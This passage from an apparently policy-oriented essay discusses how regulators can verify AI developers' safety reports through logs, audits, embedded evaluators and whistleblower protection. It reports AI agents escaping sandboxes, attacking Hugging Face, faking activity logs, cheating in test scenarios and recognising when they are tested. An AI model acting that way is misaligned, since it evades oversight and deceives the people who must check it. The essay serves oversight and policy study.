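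Readers can also easily make the mistake of comparing statements made too far apart in time. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued several AI companies in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* collects the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. But it also quotes remarks that Sam Altman made in 2015. Those remarks show that Altman has worried about AI for a long time, but they are almost no evidence of what OpenAI knew about a model it released in 2026.

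### What disappeared since the last version

A reviewer should also compare each report with the previous one and list every test, measure and commitment that is missing or redefined. Developers' summaries of changes aren't enough, since Zhu found that they often failed to identify weakened commitments clearly. For example, the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its scaling policy and introduced a roadmap of nonbinding goals.

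A developer may have a good reason for a change. A test that every model now passes is no longer informative, and a commitment may have turned out to be unworkable. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from weakening. One Anthropic risk report includes a section on how the company's safeguards against new biological and chemical weapons have changed since the previous report, which gives a reviewer a place to start. For each missing item, a reviewer can ask whether the developer ran the test on the new model and, if so, what the result was.

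### How much software can help

Language models can do much of the tedious work of matching documents, as they did in Zhu's study of safety frameworks and Allmendinger and colleagues' study of company filings. Matching by keyword would be less reliable. The COMPare team knows it made two errors out of 756 discrepancies, both involving outcomes reported in different words from those in the plan.

But these studies compared a document with something else. They didn't test whether software can spot a misleading report by reading it alone, and a regulator shouldn't assume that it can. One way to test this would be to delete a material fact from some of a set of thorough reports, then count how often the software flagged the omission and how often it flagged unaltered reports.

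The share of honest claims that the software flags matters a lot. Suppose a report makes 200 claims, 10 of them misleading, and the software flags 80% of the misleading claims and 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 8 misleading claims and 19 honest ones, so about 70% of its flags will be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask the developer about a claim, but not enough to support an accusation.

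### Omissions that leave no trace

A reviewer can also find nothing wrong with a report that hides a great deal. Researchers often look for missing trials by plotting each trial's result against its size, because unpublished failures tend to leave a gap on one side of the plot among the small trials. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* drew these plots for the 12 antidepressants. The plots showed no visible sign of missing trials for any of the drugs, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* applies a statistical test to the same data. However, such methods need many comparable trials, and a safety report may contain only one or two results for each danger.

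If a developer never promised to run a test and never mentions it, a reviewer can't tell from the report that the test produced an alarming result. The reviewer can ask every developer, "Have you run any test of this model's biological-weapons abilities that your report doesn't mention?", but can't tell from the answer alone whether a "no" is true.

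## Checking a report against records, staff and independent tests

To find out whether a developer's "no" is true, a regulator needs evidence that the developer didn't write for regulators, such as a test log, an internal message or an account from someone who was there. Officials at the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had none of these when they decided how much training pilots needed for Boeing's 737 MAX.

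### What Boeing left out

Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. Boeing told the FAA group responsible for training that MCAS would operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to low speeds, including those soon after take-off. Mark Forkner, the plane's chief technical pilot, discovered the change in a simulator that November and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

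Prosecutors later said that neither man corrected the FAA group's understanding. In January 2017 Forkner asked the agency to delete MCAS from its training report, saying the software worked "way outside the normal operating envelope", and the final report didn't mention it. Boeing had money at stake, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

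Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing gave Forkner's messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, but the FAA didn't see them until October 2019.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal fine, and most of the rest went to airlines. A federal prosecutor described what Boeing's employees had told the FAA as "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions". In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the government offered to drop the case if Boeing paid or invested about $1.1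 billion. The same judge dismissed the charge that November, although he doubted that this served the public.

Forkner was the only person to stand trial. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the change and that his messages were about a faulty simulator. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. A private message can therefore reveal an omission without proving that anyone committed a crime, which is another reason to let regulators fine the company for negligence.

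The FAA's training group could not have found the omission by reading Boeing's filings, because the description of MCAS matched the original design and gave no hint of a later one. But according to the 2021 settlement, other Boeing employees had described the wider use of MCAS to different FAA officials, who were judging whether the plane was airworthy. The agency already had the missing fact in another office. Comparing what a company has told different officials is probably the easiest check, so an AI law should let agencies share confidential filings with one another.

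### Six ways to check, from logs to laboratory tests

The table lists the main methods, starting with the least intrusive.

| Method | What it can expose | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling preserved test logs | Selected results, missing denominators | Tests that nobody logged or ran | Storage and a few specialists |
| Interviews | Weak elicitation, hidden disagreement | What staff don't know or won't say | Staff time |
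| Inspection | A different model, safeguards that exist only on paper | Changes after the visit | Disruption and security risks |
| Audits | Narrow definitions, departures from a framework | Anything outside the agreed scope | High fees |
| Evaluators inside the company | Trouble during training and internal use | Anything beyond their access | Months of scarce experts' time |
| The regulator's own tests | Weak elicitation, overconfident claims about safeguards | Past failures and internal events | Expert staff, computing power and secure premises |

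Sampling logs can be surprisingly effective. Suppose the developer in the running example has 1,000 records of biology tests, and seven of them show the failed versions. An official who reads 300 records at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one failure:

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁷ ≈ 92%

Reading 100 records gives a 52% chance of exposing the half-truth. If there is already a 10% chance that someone else will expose it, checking one report in five and reading 300 records for each raises the overall chance to about 27%. This is just above the 25% needed for the proposed fines to deter this developer.

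This works only if the log is complete. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents, but it doesn't require them to keep their test logs. A law could require developers to number every run automatically and send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each record, which is a short code computed from its contents. If someone later edits a record, the fingerprint no longer matches, and a deleted record leaves a gap in the numbering. A developer could still run a test outside the logging system, so an official should also compare the computing time in the logs with the company's total. The models must also have no access to the logging software, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their activity logs.

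Logs rarely record what anyone thought of a result. An engineer might have labelled the seven failures "pilot runs", while a colleague remembers that the team treated them as real tests until it saw the results. Interviewers can discover such differences by asking several people the same narrow questions separately. They will learn less if the company's lawyer sits in on every interview.

Inspectors can check whether the monitor described in a report is running and which version of a model the staff are using. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American nuclear plants, and its rules entitle them to immediate access. An AI regulator might find such access harder to arrange. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because the hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker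 review the demand first. An exception covers some closely regulated industries, but a drafter shouldn't assume that it covers AI. The law should let a developer challenge an inspection quickly in court but require the developer to preserve everything in the meantime.

Auditors combine these methods and give an opinion on whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. Even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard elsewhere, such as independent auditors who rely heavily on information the company hasn't published. One proposed scale for AI audits has four levels, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An audit near the bottom of the scale might confirm every number in a report but miss the abandoned tests, so finding deliberate half-truths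 requires an audit closer to the top.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. After Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access".

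In November, OpenAI named the first four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study models' internal workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

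Apollo's part is the closest to checking a safety report. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims they will assess:

- Training did not reward models for undermining their developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
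- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

Each of these claims could appear in a system card, and a regulator reading the card would have no way to check it.

The agreement limits what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo about seven failed tests and OpenAI refused to confirm them, Apollo could still report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, which they wouldn't learn from an ordinary half-truth.

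Access is the more serious problem. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts the team without OpenAI's approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The same restriction at Boeing would have kept an evaluator from seeing Forkner's messages. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

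Researchers at Nightingale also warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, since an evaluator with limited access can find problems, but its failure to find any doesn't provide much reassurance.

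*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if an evaluator finds that a safety report is misleading, the regulator should hear immediately, even if the public has to wait, because a delay lets the developer keep benefiting from the report.

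### When outside tests disagree with the report

A government that runs its own tests doesn't have to trust the developer's account of the results. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex, which weakened OpenAI's case that such jailbreaks would be hard to find.

An outside test can also support one part of a report and weaken another. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also disclosed that the new model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. The British institute's results support that disclosure, because a pre-release version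 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of cases. They also make the drop from 39% to 3.1% harder to interpret, since the model might have become better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both. The institute and Anthropic ran different tests, so the 96% figure can't be applied directly to Anthropic's results.

Private testers can also compare companies. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and measured how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

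| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If Google truthfully said that its newest model rarely cheats, a reader might assume the same of another Google model that cheats in most runs. A developer could also train its models to do well on these scenarios once it knows them, so a regulator should keep some of its own tests secret.

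Two tests can disagree without anyone having misled the regulator. Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards fail in 1% of attempts, and an outside tester sees six failures in 100 independent attempts. If the true failure rate in the outside test were 1%, six or more failures would occur only about once in 1,900 such tests, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the tester may have used a different version, harder prompts or more skilled attackers. The two virology scores for o3 differed because of the answer format. The regulator should ask the developer to rerun the outside test on the model in the report before accusing it of misleading anyone.

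Tests by outsiders also can't show which tests the developer ran earlier. A regulator might run the eighth version of the biology test several times and find that the pass was lucky, but it would still need the logs or the staff to learn about the first seven versions.

### What regulators can demand today

California receives many of the reports but has few ways to verify them. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company or test a model. The Attorney General can subpoena documents and testimony, but usually does so after something has gone wrong. The state's new scheme for certifying independent reviewers may help, although independent testing isn't mandatory yet.

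Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in a Carnegie Endowment report that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They present SB 53 largely as a way to generate evidence for later laws. If nobody checks that evidence, a half-truth could mislead legislators as well as the office that received it.

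New York's amended RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience examining companies than California's emergency office. But its AI work will be new, and the Attorney General will still bring the lawsuits.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can ask for access to the model's source code, and the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. These powers would help expose weak elicitation or a difference between the tested and released models. But they focus on the model and its documentation, so they may miss evidence like the messages between employees that revealed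 Boeing's omission.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate deceptive business practices without an AI-specific law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had issued the subpoenas as part of an investigation it began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) adds that the agency has demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies have received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

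Testimony could reveal the reasoning behind a report if questioners follow up on evasive answers. The FTC's consumer-protection mandate fits misleading public assurances better than misleading confidential filings, and the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's dispute with OpenAI shows how far a subpoena can fall short of an inspection. The state served a subpoena on September 30, 2026, and on November 16 it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims it believes are true but hasn't yet proved.

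The first set of allegations in the California Department of Justice's complaint concerns what OpenAI told the public. The company allegedly said that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight" and that its sandboxes were strong enough to keep models from escaping and causing damage. The state calls these assurances misleading. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards while testing and training its models and that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

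A claim of constant oversight might mislead people even if it were true, because they will probably imagine humans watching. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has told Congress that many frontier companies supervise the models they test mainly by using other AI systems to monitor them or instructions in the prompt to restrain them.

The second set of allegations concerns more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted to the Attorney General's office. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had made public at most about a third of them.

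This gap amounts to a half-truth only if OpenAI suggested that its list of disclosed incidents was complete or typical. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports on worrying behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI might also have left out incidents that it was still investigating, or counted several related escapes as one. A full list with dates would show which explanation is right.

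The state says OpenAI refused to provide that list. It says the company answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, the Attorney General received little that would expose an omission, because OpenAI had written nearly all of it for people outside the company.

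OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. In a statement to CNBC, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It accused the state of singling it out over a problem that it said every major AI lab has found, and said it would keep sharing information with the Attorney General's office. In the quoted statement, OpenAI doesn't explain the difference between 80 and 27.

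The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law's ban on deceiving the public and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state didn't sue under SB 53, probably in part because it would then have had to connect OpenAI's assurances to catastrophic risk.

The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, any profits from the violations, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial court counted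 items such as individual brochures. A widely read assurance could therefore cost OpenAI more under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

OpenAI will probably argue that phrases like "robust monitoring" are puffery. The state will have a stronger case if it can point to a specific assurance, the date OpenAI made it and an internal record of what the company knew at the time. By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI did not appear to have filed a formal answer.

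### Staff who know what is missing

The engineers who ran a test know about its failed versions, and SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation for reporting concerns. A protected employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

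The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out an engineer on a product team who notices that the released model differs from the tested one. It also leaves out contractors, including the outsiders developers often hire to attack their safeguards, who may know exactly which attacks a report omits. California's general whistleblower law helps a little, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. But a misleading account of an AI escape may not violate any specific law. The EU's AI Act extends EU whistleblower rules, which also cover contractors and former staff, to people who report breaches of the act.

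SB 53 also doesn't address employees who talk to outside evaluators. This became important in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

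The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. NPR describes him as the technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

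Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share. OpenAI has good reasons to protect things like security details and unreleased research. But someone whose job is to help investigators can hardly avoid handling sensitive information. Whatever the reason for the firings, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

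A law could reduce this uncertainty by listing what staff may always tell an approved evaluator, such as the number, dates and results of safety tests. If a company believes an employee has disclosed more than the law allows, it should have to notify the regulator before dismissing them. The protection should cover everyone who works on the models, including contractors and former employees. It shouldn't cover someone who gives a competitor trade secrets or publishes instructions for making a weapon.

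### Keeping the checkers independent

An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to overlook problems. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of this incentive in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher.

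For about half of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the rechecks. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a risk is low, but they should agree about how many versions of a test a developer ran. Rechecks of AI audits should therefore focus on facts like the number of versions.

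Conflicts of interest are already hard to avoid in AI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He sees the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but thinks its work inside OpenAI looks much like contract work. OpenAI's rules for the programme include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, which should help.

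Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs access, which the developer can withdraw. An evaluator may therefore accept restrictions like those on the Hugging Face investigation, because otherwise it would learn nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if a company gives their findings little weight in its decisions. A legal right of access would let evaluators publish criticism without worrying that the developer will exclude them next time.

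A right of access won't create more experts. Apollo's project will take six people four months, or two person-years, to examine one type of risk at one company. Examining four types of risk at five companies in the same depth would take 40 person-years. A few organisations are already doing much of this work. METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's risk report, investigated OpenAI's breach and joined OpenAI's new programme. Regulators and developers also compete for the same people. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

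Developers could pay for more evaluators through a levy, and small regulators could borrow specialists from national bodies like the UK institute. Officials can also save experts' time by having less specialised staff check logs first. The following rule would give them the access they need:

Under the proposed rules, a developer must keep a complete record of its safety tests for five years, in a form that reveals later changes. If it can't produce a record it had a duty to keep, a court may assume that the record was unfavourable, unless the developer proves an innocent reason for the loss. The regulator, or an evaluator it chooses, may examine the test records, test any model the developer has trained, inspect the systems used to test and monitor models, and question, without a manager present, anyone who works on them. The developer may ask a court to review a demand but must preserve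 the evidence until the court decides. Developers must fund the evaluators through a levy that the regulator collects, and an evaluator may publish what it asked to see and did not receive. A developer must not punish anyone for giving truthful information about safety to the regulator or its evaluator.

Paragraph (d) uses the unravelling argument where it is most reliable. A regulator can't fairly assume the worst about a test that may never have happened, but a gap in a numbered log shows that a run took place. The developer whose software erased seven runs could still avoid that assumption by showing how the fault occurred. To discourage developers from arranging such faults, the law should require them to report any loss of records when they discover it, before anyone asks for the missing files.
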